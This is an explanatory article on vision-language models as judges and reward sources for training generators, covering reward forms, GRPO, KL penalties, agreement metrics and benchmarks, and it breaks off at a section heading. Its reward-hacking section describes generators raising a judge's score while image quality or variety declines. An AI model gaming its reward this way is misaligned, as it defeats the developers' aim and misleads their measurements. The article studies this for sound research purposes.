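# Vision-language models as judges and reward sources for training

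## How a model's verdict becomes a training signal

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. Papers also call it a multimodal large language model (MLLM). It can answer a question about a photograph or choose the better of two captions for the photograph. Developers increasingly use VLMs instead of people to score captions, answers about images and generated images, and then train another model on those scores.

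Here, a *judge* is any VLM that developers use to score or compare outputs, even if nobody trained it for that. A *reward model* is a model that developers trained to score outputs, and later training is meant to raise those scores. A *critic* is an open judge (one whose weights anyone can download) that developers trained to explain its verdicts in words as well as give them. The *generator* is the model being trained, whether it writes text about images or makes images.

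### VLMs, CLIP and the two grading jobs

*PromptEcho* (2026), a method for training image generators, lists LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen-VL as representative open VLM families. The Qwen-VL series alone has gone from Qwen-VL through Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL, so a weakness in one version of a judge may be gone in the next.

CLIP is older and simpler than a VLM judge. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two networks together, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. For each batch of N images and their N captions, training raised the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point the same way) of the N true pairs and lowered it for the N² − N false ones. Training on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet put images and texts in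 one shared space, where the closeness of an image to a text can serve as a score for how well they match. The score takes little compute, but it is a single number without reasons. CLIP was also trained only to match whole captions to images, which rarely depends on details such as whether a cup is to the left or right of a plate, whereas a VLM can be asked about the cup's position directly.

Judges evaluate either text about an image, such as a caption or an answer to a question, or an image made from a prompt. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists miscounted objects, misread spatial relations and invented image content as the characteristic errors in text about images. According to *Think Before You Score* (2026), evaluation of generated images typically covers adherence to the prompt and visual quality. For edited images, it also covers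 whether the edit is correct and the rest of the picture is intact.

Some questions about images have a checkable answer, such as a multiple-choice letter, but most captions and generated pictures can't be checked this way. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts images with mathematics and programming, where a known answer can supply the reward. Without a known answer, the judge has to supply the reward, either by scoring one output alone (pointwise judging) or by choosing between two (pairwise judging). *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that pointwise scoring is more common in reward models.

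### Why developers replace human raters

The plainest reason to use a model's labels instead of people's is cost. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that as of 2026 one piece of human preference data costs around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a frontier AI model costs less than a cent. At those prices, 100,000 labels would cost about $100,000 or more from people and under $1,000 from a model. Lambert writes about language models, and a judge that must also process images may cost somewhat more per label, but it would still cost much less than people.

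Reinforcement learning requires scores for outputs that the generator has just produced, and new scores after every update. Human raters cannot score them that quickly. Lin and colleagues point out that preference annotations also become obsolete as models advance and new tasks arise. A dataset of mistakes made by a 2023 image generator probably contains many malformed hands but few of the subtler errors that a 2026 generator makes.

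AI preference data brings savings, but its errors differ from those in human data. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI preference data is low-noise and high-bias. Random disagreement among raters largely cancels out over many labels, but a bias recurs in label after label, so a generator in training will drift towards whatever the bias favours. This is probably the most important thing to keep in mind about model judges. Lambert also observes that companies still use human data and often treat it as a major technical advantage.

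CLIP came first, and was used early on to guide captioning and text-to-image models and to filter training data (*Who's in and who's out?*, 2024). Researchers then adapted such encoders to human taste, building PickScore and HPSv2 on CLIP (*Joint Reward Modeling*, 2026) and ImageReward on BLIP, another image-text model. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues computed a reward for image generation by having LLaVA, a VLM, describe each picture and comparing the description with the prompt. Developers next collected preference labels from GPT-4V, a proprietary VLM from OpenAI, and used such labels to train open critics and reward models. By 2025 there were several reward model designs, and *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) compared three of them on the same training data.

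### Filtering and preference pairs

A verdict can enter training in three ways, and filtering is the simplest. The generator produces several outputs for each prompt, the judge scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the generator on the best ones. Lambert calls this rejection sampling and reports that successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt. Black and colleagues describe two variants: one keeps every output above a fixed threshold, and the other keeps all outputs but weights each by an exponential of its reward.

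The rule for choosing the best outputs affects which prompts the generator trains on. Lambert works through an example with five prompts and four outputs each. Taking the top output for every prompt selects outputs with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five highest scores overall selects two outputs for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best score was 0.6. The second rule makes sense only if a score of 0.7 means the same on every prompt, which is hard for a judge to achieve. Filtering also discards information, since the generator never trains on the rejected outputs and so gets no direct signal about what to avoid.

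Preference pairs keep that information. A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same input, one of them labelled better, and the label can come from a person or a judge. The usual way to turn pairs into a reward model is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every output has a hidden strength r and that the probability of A beating B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

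The reward model estimates r. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the estimates assign to the label:

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

If the two scores are equal, the model gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the winner leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the other output's. Adding the same constant to all scores leaves the probabilities and losses unchanged, so a reward of 3 from such a model is meaningful only in comparison with the reward for another output.

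Developers usually build the reward model by taking an existing VLM and replacing its final layer, which predicts words, with one that produces a single number. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) does this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trains it on a winning and a losing image for each prompt. When the labels come from a judge, the reward model also learns the judge's errors.

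Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the generator directly on the preference pairs. The loss falls as the better output becomes more likely relative to the worse one, with each output's probability measured against its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model.

### Reinforcement learning on scores

Both filtering and DPO can work from a batch of verdicts that developers collect once. Reinforcement learning instead keeps the judge in the loop. For image generators the cycle, as *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, has four steps:

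1. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, each from different random noise.
2. The judge or reward model scores every image.
3. The algorithm converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each image is than the rest of its group.
4. An update makes images with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, and the cycle starts again with the changed generator.

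The method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and its central quantity is the *group-relative advantage*:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a judge scores four images for one prompt at 3, 4, 4 and 5. The mean is 4. The squared deviations are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5, and the square root of that is a standard deviation of 0.71. The advantages are therefore −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update moves the generator away from the first image and towards the last, while the two middling ones have no direct effect. (This follows the definition in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of squares by the group size. Dividing by one less than the group size would give ±1.22.)

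*JKO-GRPO* (2026) notes that when all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group carries no learning signal. A judge that gives every reasonable image 4 out of 5 is therefore useless here, even if people would agree with each score. Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem. Scores of 3.9, 4, 4 and 4.1 produce exactly the same advantages as 3, 4, 4 and 5, so a difference that may be only noise in the judge affects the generator as much as a real one. Lambert discusses this bias towards low-variance groups and describes Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but leaves out the division. However, prompts on which only one or two outputs succeed then count for less, and those may be the most instructive.

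GRPO also limits the size of each update. It divides an output's probability under the updated generator by its probability under the version that produced it. Once this ratio moves outside a narrow band around 1 in the desired direction, the output stops contributing to the update. Many current image generators required a further adaptation because they use flow matching, which turns random noise into a picture along a deterministic path. The probabilities of individual steps along this path take a lot of computation, and there is little variation to learn from. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solved this by adding randomness at every step in a way that preserves the overall distribution of images.

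### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

All of this raises the judge's score, but developers want images and answers that people find good, and the score is only a proxy for that. *Reward hacking* means raising the score without making the images and answers better, or while making them worse. Lambert connects it to the popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert also describes how it typically unfolds, with the training reward climbing throughout while real quality rises, peaks and then declines.

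Reward hacking differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. A generator that hacks its reward may also score well on new prompts, because it has become better at raising the proxy score. Testing on held-out prompts with the same judge will therefore not reveal the problem. Detecting it requires a different measure or human evaluation.

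The standard precaution is to keep the generator close to where it started. Developers store a frozen copy of the starting model and subtract a penalty from the objective:

objective = reward − β × KL(generator ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets its weight. The divergence is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all possible outputs x, where P is the current generator and Q is the starting model. If nothing has changed, the sum is zero. If a generator starts out making 99% photographs and 1% watercolours and ends up making half of each, the divergence is 1.61. A change from half and half to 99% photographs gives only 0.64. The penalty therefore falls most heavily on outputs that the starting model would hardly ever have produced, which presumably include many exploits of a judge.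 However, it does not distinguish harmful changes from useful ones, and it does not correct the judge.

The penalty is optional. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), writing about language models, notes that many implementations set β to zero. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of omitting the penalty when training an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained it on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position. The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95 with or without the penalty. Image quality on other prompts, as scored automatically by DeQA, fell from 4.07 to 4.01 with the penalty and to 2.77 without it. The reward came from fixed rules rather than a VLM, so training on even a fairly objective check can cause this kind of damage. Training took longer with the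 penalty, and some prompts still showed reward hacking.

In another run, Liu and colleagues used PickScore, the scorer trained on human preferences, as the reward. Without the penalty, automatic measures of image quality stayed steady, and DeQA rose slightly to 4.16. But the images converged on a single style, and different random seeds produced nearly identical images for the same prompt. A judge that scores one image at a time cannot detect this loss of variety.

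## Choosing the form of the verdict: score, comparison, probability or prompt likelihood

The same VLM can produce a useful or a harmful reward depending on how developers get a number out of it. Reinforcement learning is especially sensitive to this choice because it relies on small differences between outputs for the same prompt.

### Written scores and comparisons

The simplest method is to give the judge the image, the accompanying text and a description of the criterion, and ask for a numerical score. *MINOS* (2025), which evaluates both text about images and generated images, is instructed to write a short analysis followed by a rating from 1 to 5. For answers about images, its criterion combines helpfulness, relevance and accuracy. A written score works with any judge, including a proprietary one that returns only text, and can cover any quality a developer can describe. Writing the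 analysis is slow because a VLM generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

A written score is also coarse, but the VLM computes a probability for every possible digit before it writes one. *Uniworld-V2* (2025), a method for training image editors, uses these probabilities as its reward. It asks for a score from 0 to 5, rescales the probabilities of the six digits so that they sum to 1, and takes the average:

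expected score = Σ s × p(s), summed over s = 0 to 5

Suppose that for two images the judge gives the digit 4 a probability of 0.6. The remaining probability is 0.3 on 5 and 0.1 on 3 for image A, and 0.1 on 5 and 0.3 on 3 for image B. The most probable written score is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.2 for A and 3.8 for B.

A judge can also compare two outputs. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, trained a reward model to say whether one image is better than another, and used the probability of its answer as the reward:

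reward = P("yes" | image 1, image 2, prompt, instructions), for the question "Is image 2 better than image 1?"

Comparing every pair in a group of 16 images takes 120 calls, while scoring each image alone takes 16. Wu and colleagues avoid most of the comparisons by picking one strong image per prompt in advance and comparing each new image only with that one.

### The probability of "yes"

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, proposed VQAScore, which puts the whole prompt into one fixed question:

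VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{prompt}'? Please answer yes or no.")

Reading the probability of "yes" takes a single forward pass (one run of the model over its input) and no text generation. The probability also keeps information that a written answer loses. Lin, Pathak and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80% of a set of questions whose correct answer was "no". A judge with that bias can still rank images if it gives "yes" a higher probability for the correct ones.

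They tested VQAScore on Winoground, a benchmark of 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. To pass an example, a metric must pick the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. Random guessing passes 16.7% of examples and people pass 85.5%. CLIP passed 7.8%, and VQAScore with LLaVA-1.5 passed 29.8%. Two years later, in *DEPICT*, Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026) ran VQAScore with its original question on Qwen3.5-27B, and it passed 75.5%, so a developer can improve this kind of judge a great deal by swapping in a newer VLM.

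### Splitting the prompt into small questions

One "yes" for a long prompt can hide a small error. *TIFA* (2023) therefore generates multiple-choice questions from the prompt and has a VLM answer them from the image. The score is the share of answers that match the prompt:

TIFA score = matching answers / number of questions

Later methods switched to yes-or-no questions and assumed that the right answer is always "yes". Ramos and colleagues show that this fails on negation. If the prompt is "a kitchen with no people" and the question is "Are there people?", a faithful picture gets a low score. Their remedy is to ask each question twice, once with the image and once with only the prompt, and to score the probability that the two answers agree:

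agreement = P(yes | image) × P(yes | prompt) + P(no | image) × P(no | prompt)

If the judge gives "no" a probability of 0.95 and "yes" 0.05 in both cases, the kitchen scores 0.905 instead of 0.05. On a benchmark of captions with negations, where the metric must pick the right caption out of four, the agreement rule raised accuracy from 19.1% to 88.3% with Qwen3.5-27B. VQAScore reached 84.7% because its single question contains the negation.

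DEPICT averages the agreement score with VQAScore and matches human ratings more closely than either score alone. On GenAI-Bench, a set of 9,600 rated images, its rank correlation with human ratings (where 1 means identical order) was 0.720, compared with 0.698 for VQAScore and 0.671 for the agreement score. One weakness is that the same VLM answers for both the prompt and the picture, so if it wrongly reports an object in both, the error counts as agreement.

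Splitting a prompt into questions takes longer. On one NVIDIA B300 chip, Ramos and colleagues measured 0.10 seconds per image for VQAScore and 0.49 for DEPICT. Writing the questions takes most of DEPICT's time, but a developer who scores a group of images for one prompt needs to write them only once.

### The likelihood of the prompt

All the methods so far ask the judge for a judgement. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, instead measure how easily a VLM could have written the prompt after seeing the image. For a prompt x of T tokens and a generated image y, their SpectraReward is the mean log-probability of the prompt's tokens given the image:

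reward(x, y) = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, y), summed over t = 1 to T − 1

The VLM receives the image and the finished prompt and, without generating any text, computes the probability of each token given the image and the tokens before it in one forward pass. The reward is the average log probability of the scored tokens. Suppose these are "two" and "cats". If a picture of two cats gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the reward is (−0.69 − 0.22) / 2 = −0.46. If a picture of five cats lowers the probability of "two" to 0.05 and leaves that of "cats" unchanged, the reward falls to −1.61. In test pairs, Huang and colleagues found that a wrong count mainly lowered the probability of the number word, and that showing a chair instead of a guitar sharply lowered the probability of "guitar".

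*PromptEcho*, published three months earlier, uses almost the same reward, but first gives the VLM the instruction "Describe this image in detail." To target the marketing text on posters, it instead asks the VLM to list that text and measures the likelihood of the intended text. With this reward, the share of posters with every character correct rose from 68% to 75%.

The method requires a judge that reveals the probabilities of a text the developer supplies, which in practice usually means an open model.

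### Why the language prior cancels

Some prompts are easier to predict than others whatever the image shows. "A dog on a sofa" is a more common phrase than "a sofa on a dog", and a VLM will give it a higher probability even for a blank picture. This is the VLM's language prior. One could correct for it by subtracting b, the mean log-probability of the same prompt without an image. Huang and colleagues point out that group-relative training makes the correction unnecessary. Every image in the group has the same prompt and therefore the same b, so the group's mean reward falls by b as well:

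(reward − b) − (mean reward − b) = reward − mean reward

The standard deviation doesn't change either. If three images have rewards of −1.2, −1.4 and −1.6, and b is −2.0, the corrected rewards are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. With either the original or the corrected rewards, the images lie 0.2 above the mean, at the mean and 0.2 below it.

The prior cancels only when the images being compared share a prompt. If a developer filters images by taking the highest scores across many prompts, the prior will favour images for commonplace prompts. The prior also doesn't cancel when the outputs being compared are texts, as *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated on Winoground. The paper scored image-caption pairs by the likelihood of the caption under LLaVA-1.5, then corrected for the prior by dividing by the caption's probability given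 an image of random noise. The correction raised the score from 36.3% to 44.3% on choosing between two captions for an image. The score for choosing between two images for a caption stayed at 37.0%, because the correction divides both images' scores by the same number. On another benchmark, which made its wrong captions by shuffling words, a VLM given only noise picked the right caption out of five 99.1% of the time.

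### What happened when generators trained on each form

Huang and colleagues compared the reward forms by training BAGEL, a unified multimodal model with one branch that reads images and another that generates them. They used AWM, a method related to GRPO that also uses group-relative advantages, with 16 images per prompt. They tested the generator on GenEval, scored here out of 100, and on TIIF-Bench, which checks how well images follow short and long instructions.

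| Reward used in training | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Written score from 1 to 5 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 76.0 |
| Probability of "yes" | 83.1 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| Split questions (DVReward) | 88.0 | 83.3 | 83.7 |
| Prompt likelihood | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

Training on written scores made the generator worse. Training on the yes-probability helped a little on short instructions but slightly lowered the GenEval score, while training on prompt likelihood improved every score. The DVReward figures come from a separate comparison in the same paper, which used the same training algorithm. They suggest that split questions are a serious alternative to prompt likelihood, since they scored only 1.5 points lower on GenEval.

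The 89.5 is identical to the paper's result with BAGEL's own image-reading branch as the judge, so that branch was presumably the judge in this comparison. With Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B as an external judge, prompt likelihood reached 88.3, so most of the gain does not depend on self-judging. (The paper also compares judges of different sizes, and bigger was not always better.)

*PromptEcho* contains a second comparison of written scores and prompt likelihood, with Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge for both and Z-Image as the generator. Gemini 3 Flash compared pictures from each trained generator with those from the original. The generator trained on prompt likelihood won 61.5% of the comparisons and lost 34.7%. The one trained on written scores won 28.0% and lost 31.3%. Training on prompt likelihood raised the GenEval score from 0.75 to 0.82, while training on written scores raised it to 0.76.

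### Why coarse scores make a poor signal

*PromptEcho* attributes this to tied scores. The judge often gave every image in a group the same score, and such a group has no effect on the generator. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, but one of its results is consistent with the explanation. Ties made up 40.8% of the evaluator's comparisons between the score-trained generator and the original, but only 3.8% when the generator was trained with prompt likelihood instead. Training on written scores had apparently changed the generator rather little.

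Ties also seem to occur outside training. In *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report how accurately judges pick the image that better matches a prompt, with and without ties. EvalAlign, a judge that writes its ratings, scored 64.6% without ties and 11.7% with them, which suggests that it gave most pairs equal scores. VQAScore hardly changed, scoring 63.8% without ties and 63.2% with them. But the two judges use different VLMs, so the form of the verdict may not explain the whole gap.

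Noise might explain why BAGEL got worse, but ties cannot. If 15 images score 4 and one scores 5, dividing by the standard deviation gives the higher-scoring image an advantage of +3.87 and the others −0.26. If the 5 was an accident of sampling, the update pulls the generator strongly towards an arbitrary image. Such errors should partly cancel over many groups, though. Poor calibration would do more lasting damage, because a judge that regularly gives a 5 to attractive pictures with a missing object pushes the generator in the same direction every time.

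Huang and colleagues name calibration and scoring noise as the weaknesses of direct scoring, but they did not measure either. Their experiment clearly shows that the form of the reward matters. Finding out why would require scoring the same images repeatedly, counting the tied groups, and training on the expected score as well as the written one.

Their yes-probability reward involves no random sampling and rarely produces exact ties, but it still achieved little, so removing ties and sampling noise is probably not enough. Perhaps the probability is close to 1 for every roughly correct image, and the remaining differences mean little.

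The yes-probability agrees fairly well with people, so its poor results in training are surprising. Part of the reason may be that the correlations in *DEPICT* pool images for many different prompts. A metric can raise its correlation there by giving lower scores to images for hard prompts, which tend to be worse, but this doesn't help it rank a group of images for the same prompt. Prompt likelihood is not always the better measure, either. On Winoground with LLaVA-1.5, VQAScore chose the right image for both captions in 41.3% of examples, against 37.0% for caption likelihood. The training evidence for preferring prompt likelihood to the yes-probability comes from a single experiment, whereas two experiments with different generators count against written scores.

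### What prompt likelihood can miss

The reward depends only on how probable the words of the prompt are, so for "a woman waving", a hand with six fingers, an ugly composition or a stray object in the background will hardly lower it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that SpectraReward does not directly optimise beauty or safety and suggest adding specialised reward models for them. They also mention details that a prompt implies without stating, such as steam rising from hot coffee.

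Length is another concern, because one wrong word has little effect on the average over a long prompt. Huang and colleagues tried normalising each token's score before averaging, but found no consistent benefit. *PromptEcho* adds that a single forward pass does not allow step-by-step reasoning, and that the reward may be unreliable where the VLM lacks expertise, such as in detecting subtle errors in lettering.

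### Which form suits which job

Prompt likelihood is currently the best-supported choice for reinforcement learning on how well images follow their prompts, provided that something else checks the images' appearance. Split questions suit prompts with many separate requirements and show a developer which requirement the image failed, but they need the agreement rule wherever a prompt says what should be absent. For filtering a large collection, where scores must be comparable across prompts, VQAScore takes little compute and DEPICT is somewhat more accurate. Comparisons are the natural way to produce preference pairs for DPO.

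If a rule can check the requirement, a developer may not need a judge, but the gain may be limited to what the rule checks. Huang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on the GenEval score and reached 92.8 on GenEval, compared with 85.7 when they trained with SpectraReward. On long TIIF-Bench instructions, the model trained on GenEval scored 75.3, while the one trained with SpectraReward scored 84.6.

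A comparison, or a score against a stated criterion, suits free-text answers about images better than likelihood does. The likelihood of an answer given the image favors common phrasing, and because two answers to the same question can have different priors, comparing their likelihoods does not remove this bias. Correcting for the prior helps with choosing captions, but a probable answer can still be unhelpful or irrelevant. With an open model as judge, the developer can avoid most ties by using the expected score instead of the written digit. With a proprietary judge that returns only text, averaging several written scores for the same answer also gives finer differences, but is slower.

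## Measuring how far a judge agrees with people

Once developers have chosen a form for the verdict, they use an agreement test to check whether the judge's verdicts match people's. People and the judge label the same outputs, and the result depends on which outputs are included and how well people agree with each other.

### Collecting the human labels

The test should use outputs like those the judge will evaluate in training. If the judge will rank 16 images that one generator made for one prompt, the test needs similar groups, because pairs from a strong and a weak generator are easier to judge. Several people should label each item independently, without knowing which model made it.

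One label per item is too few because people differ in taste and strictness. In *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (Shih, Wu and Chen, 2026), three annotators scored the same answers from 0 to 5. Their average scores for one model's answers about images were 2.28, 2.52 and 3.28. A judge that averaged 2.8 would seem lenient compared with the first two annotators and harsh compared with the third.

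Annotators sometimes disagree because their instructions are vague. In pilot rounds for *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) found that some annotators marked answers down over trivial points, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the researchers told annotators to look only for major errors and omissions, the share of answers on which all three annotators agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%.

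### Accuracy, rank correlation and chance-corrected agreement

For preference pairs, the usual measure is *accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the output that people preferred. Guessing gives 50%, so an accuracy of 75% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Small tests give imprecise estimates. With 400 pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 4 percentage points either way.

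*Rank correlation* suits judges that score or rank several outputs. One common version is Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose people rank four images A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D. Five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means that 75% of the pairs are in the same order. Spearman's coefficient, another common measure, is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. It gives 0.8 for the same four images, so a Spearman figure from one paper is not comparable with a Kendall figure from another.

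Labels such as "correct" and "incorrect" need *chance-corrected agreement*. If people call 90% of outputs correct and a judge calls all of them correct, the two agree 90% of the time, but the judge is useless. Scott's pi corrects for this:

pi = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the sum of the squared label shares after pooling people's labels with the judge's. For the useless judge, the pooled shares are 95% and 5%, so chance agreement is 0.905 and pi is about −0.05. Cohen's kappa uses the same formula but calculates chance agreement from the separate label shares of people and the judge.

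Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026), in *Modality Maturity Index*, report both raw and corrected agreement. Their benchmark consists of requests that call for text, images, audio, video or documents in reply. Annotators marked each output correct or incorrect. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the same outputs against written criteria that the annotators never saw, and an output counted as correct only if it met every criterion. Judge and annotators agreed on 70.8% of 1,499 outputs. Each side called between 50% and 60% of the outputs correct. Taking 55% as the pooled share:

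chance agreement = 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505

pi = (0.708 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.41

The judge therefore covers about 41% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. Correcting for chance can also change which medium looks easiest to judge. Video had the highest raw agreement, at 74.4%, but a pi of only 0.31, while audio had 73.6% and a pi of 0.45. Chance agreement, calculated from these figures, was about 63% for video and 52% for audio, so one label must have been much more common for video. Images came last on both measures, with 66.5% and 0.28.

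Some of the disagreement comes from the written criteria rather than the judge, since they can miss valid ways of fulfilling an open-ended request. But when Patel and colleagues looked at a small sample of outputs that the judge had accepted and people had rejected, most were edits or adaptations that did not stay true to the original image or video. Training an image editor with such a judge would reward these unfaithful edits.

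### The human ceiling

Whether 70% agreement is good depends on how often people agree with each other. Researchers often call this rate the human ceiling, but a judge can exceed it. Suppose each person picks the better of two images 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two people then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, while a judge that always picks the better image agrees with any one person on 80%. The comparison also favors the judge if the judge is compared with a panel's majority vote and people are compared only with each other, because a majority is less noisy than one person.

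A leave-one-out comparison avoids this problem. The tester sets one rater aside, compares that rater and the judge with the average of the others, and repeats this for every rater. *PixelBench* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test some of the newest models as judges. Twelve model configurations wrote programs that drew pixel art for 100 tasks, and ten raters with professional art backgrounds ranked the twelve results for every task. GPT-6 Astra, the main judge, scored each picture separately, from 0 to 100.

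In the leave-one-out comparison, the judge scored a tau of 0.554, slightly below the raters' average of 0.578. The ten raters scored from 0.465 to 0.649, and the judge did better than three of them. Claude Opus 5 did better than one rater, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, did worse than all ten. Comparing the judge's agreement with the panel's average ranking (0.557) to the average agreement between two raters (0.459) would, on its own, make the judge look better than a person.

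It is encouraging that the judge performed at roughly the level of a trained person, but pixel art is a narrow field, and the judge received criteria for each type of subject and a reference image for each task. With only a plain request for a quality score, its agreement with the panel was 0.528 instead of 0.557.

Hong and colleagues also compared how judges and people ranked the twelve configurations overall. The Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.958 for both GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A judge that was worse than every rater on individual tasks could still rank the configurations almost perfectly, because its errors largely cancelled over 100 tasks. That may be good enough for choosing between two generators. Agreement within each task matters more for reinforcement learning, because the update depends on the order of outputs for the same prompt. Shih and colleagues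 report strong alignment between judge and annotators, but their evidence has the same limitation, since it is mainly average scores for three models.

### The early benchmarks

Most developers first look at a public benchmark, which already has human labels. Wu describes two early ones. MLLM-as-a-Judge (2024) uses image-understanding tasks and covers pointwise and pairwise judging. MJ-Bench (2024) covers generated images, with preference data on safety, image quality, social bias and how well the image matches the text.

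VL-RewardBench, also from 2024, has 1,247 preference pairs of answers about images, divided into general instructions, hallucinations (invented image content) and reasoning. As *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) explains, papers report two scores for it. Overall accuracy counts every pair equally, while macro accuracy averages the accuracies of the separate tasks, so a small task counts as much as a large one. In the January 2025 comparison by *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025), the paper's own 7-billion-parameter reward model had the highest macro accuracy, 70.0%, and an overall accuracy of 65.8%. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) lists the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at 70.5%.

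Multimodal RewardBench, which Yasunaga and colleagues released in February 2025, is larger, with 5,211 pairs in six categories: correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short questions about images. For knowledge and mathematics questions, they sampled ten answers from one model and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, so that a judge could not identify the correct answer from differences in style between models. Experts also checked the reasoning behind the correct answers, and about 40% of the remaining examples were removed because it was flawed.

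The best judges at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 72.0%. In April 2026, *You Only Judge Once* reported 82.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of that gain may come from a change in the test, because the public version leaves out 500 pairs on hateful memes for licensing reasons, and these were among the hardest. Without them, the 2025 leaders would have scored about 73%, so the real improvement is probably closer to 9 points than to 10.

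### Multimodal RewardBench 2

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to generated images. It has 1,000 pairs of outputs for each of four tasks: generating images from text, editing images, writing replies that mix text and images, and reasoning about images. The outputs come from 23 models and agents, including the strongest image generators of 2025.

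For the first three tasks, nine VLMs judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs on which at least 90% of these verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then compared the outputs in each remaining pair on a 7-point scale. The researchers removed pairs with widely differing ratings, an average close to neutral or a tied vote, which left about half of the annotated pairs. On these, the annotators agreed with each other 95.6% of the time.

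The table shows the percentage of cases in which each judge picked the output that people preferred. For the reasoning task, the preferred output was the one with a correct answer and sound reasoning.

| Judge | Images from text | Edited images | Mixed text and images | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
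| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |

The filters partly explain the gap of about 20 points between Gemini 3 Pro and people. The first removed pairs that were easy for the judges and the second removed pairs that were hard for people, so the gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary sample of outputs. The ranking of the judges is more informative and shows rapid progress. GPT-4o, which many earlier papers used as their judge, is only about 10 points better than guessing.

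Specialised scorers did no better on images generated from text. CLIP's similarity score reached 51.0%, ImageReward 54.0%, VQAScore with Qwen2.5-VL-7B 58.3% and PickScore 58.6%. Hu and colleagues suggest that several of the reward models perform poorly because they were trained on images from much older generators.

Training a VLM specifically to judge can make up for its smaller size. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token, to describe the images first and then check each response against the description. It scored 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 58.5% for the untrained model in the original results. That is about level with Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger proprietary model, since the 0.7-point lead is within the sampling error of a test with 4,000 pairs.

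### Where judges and people part over generated images

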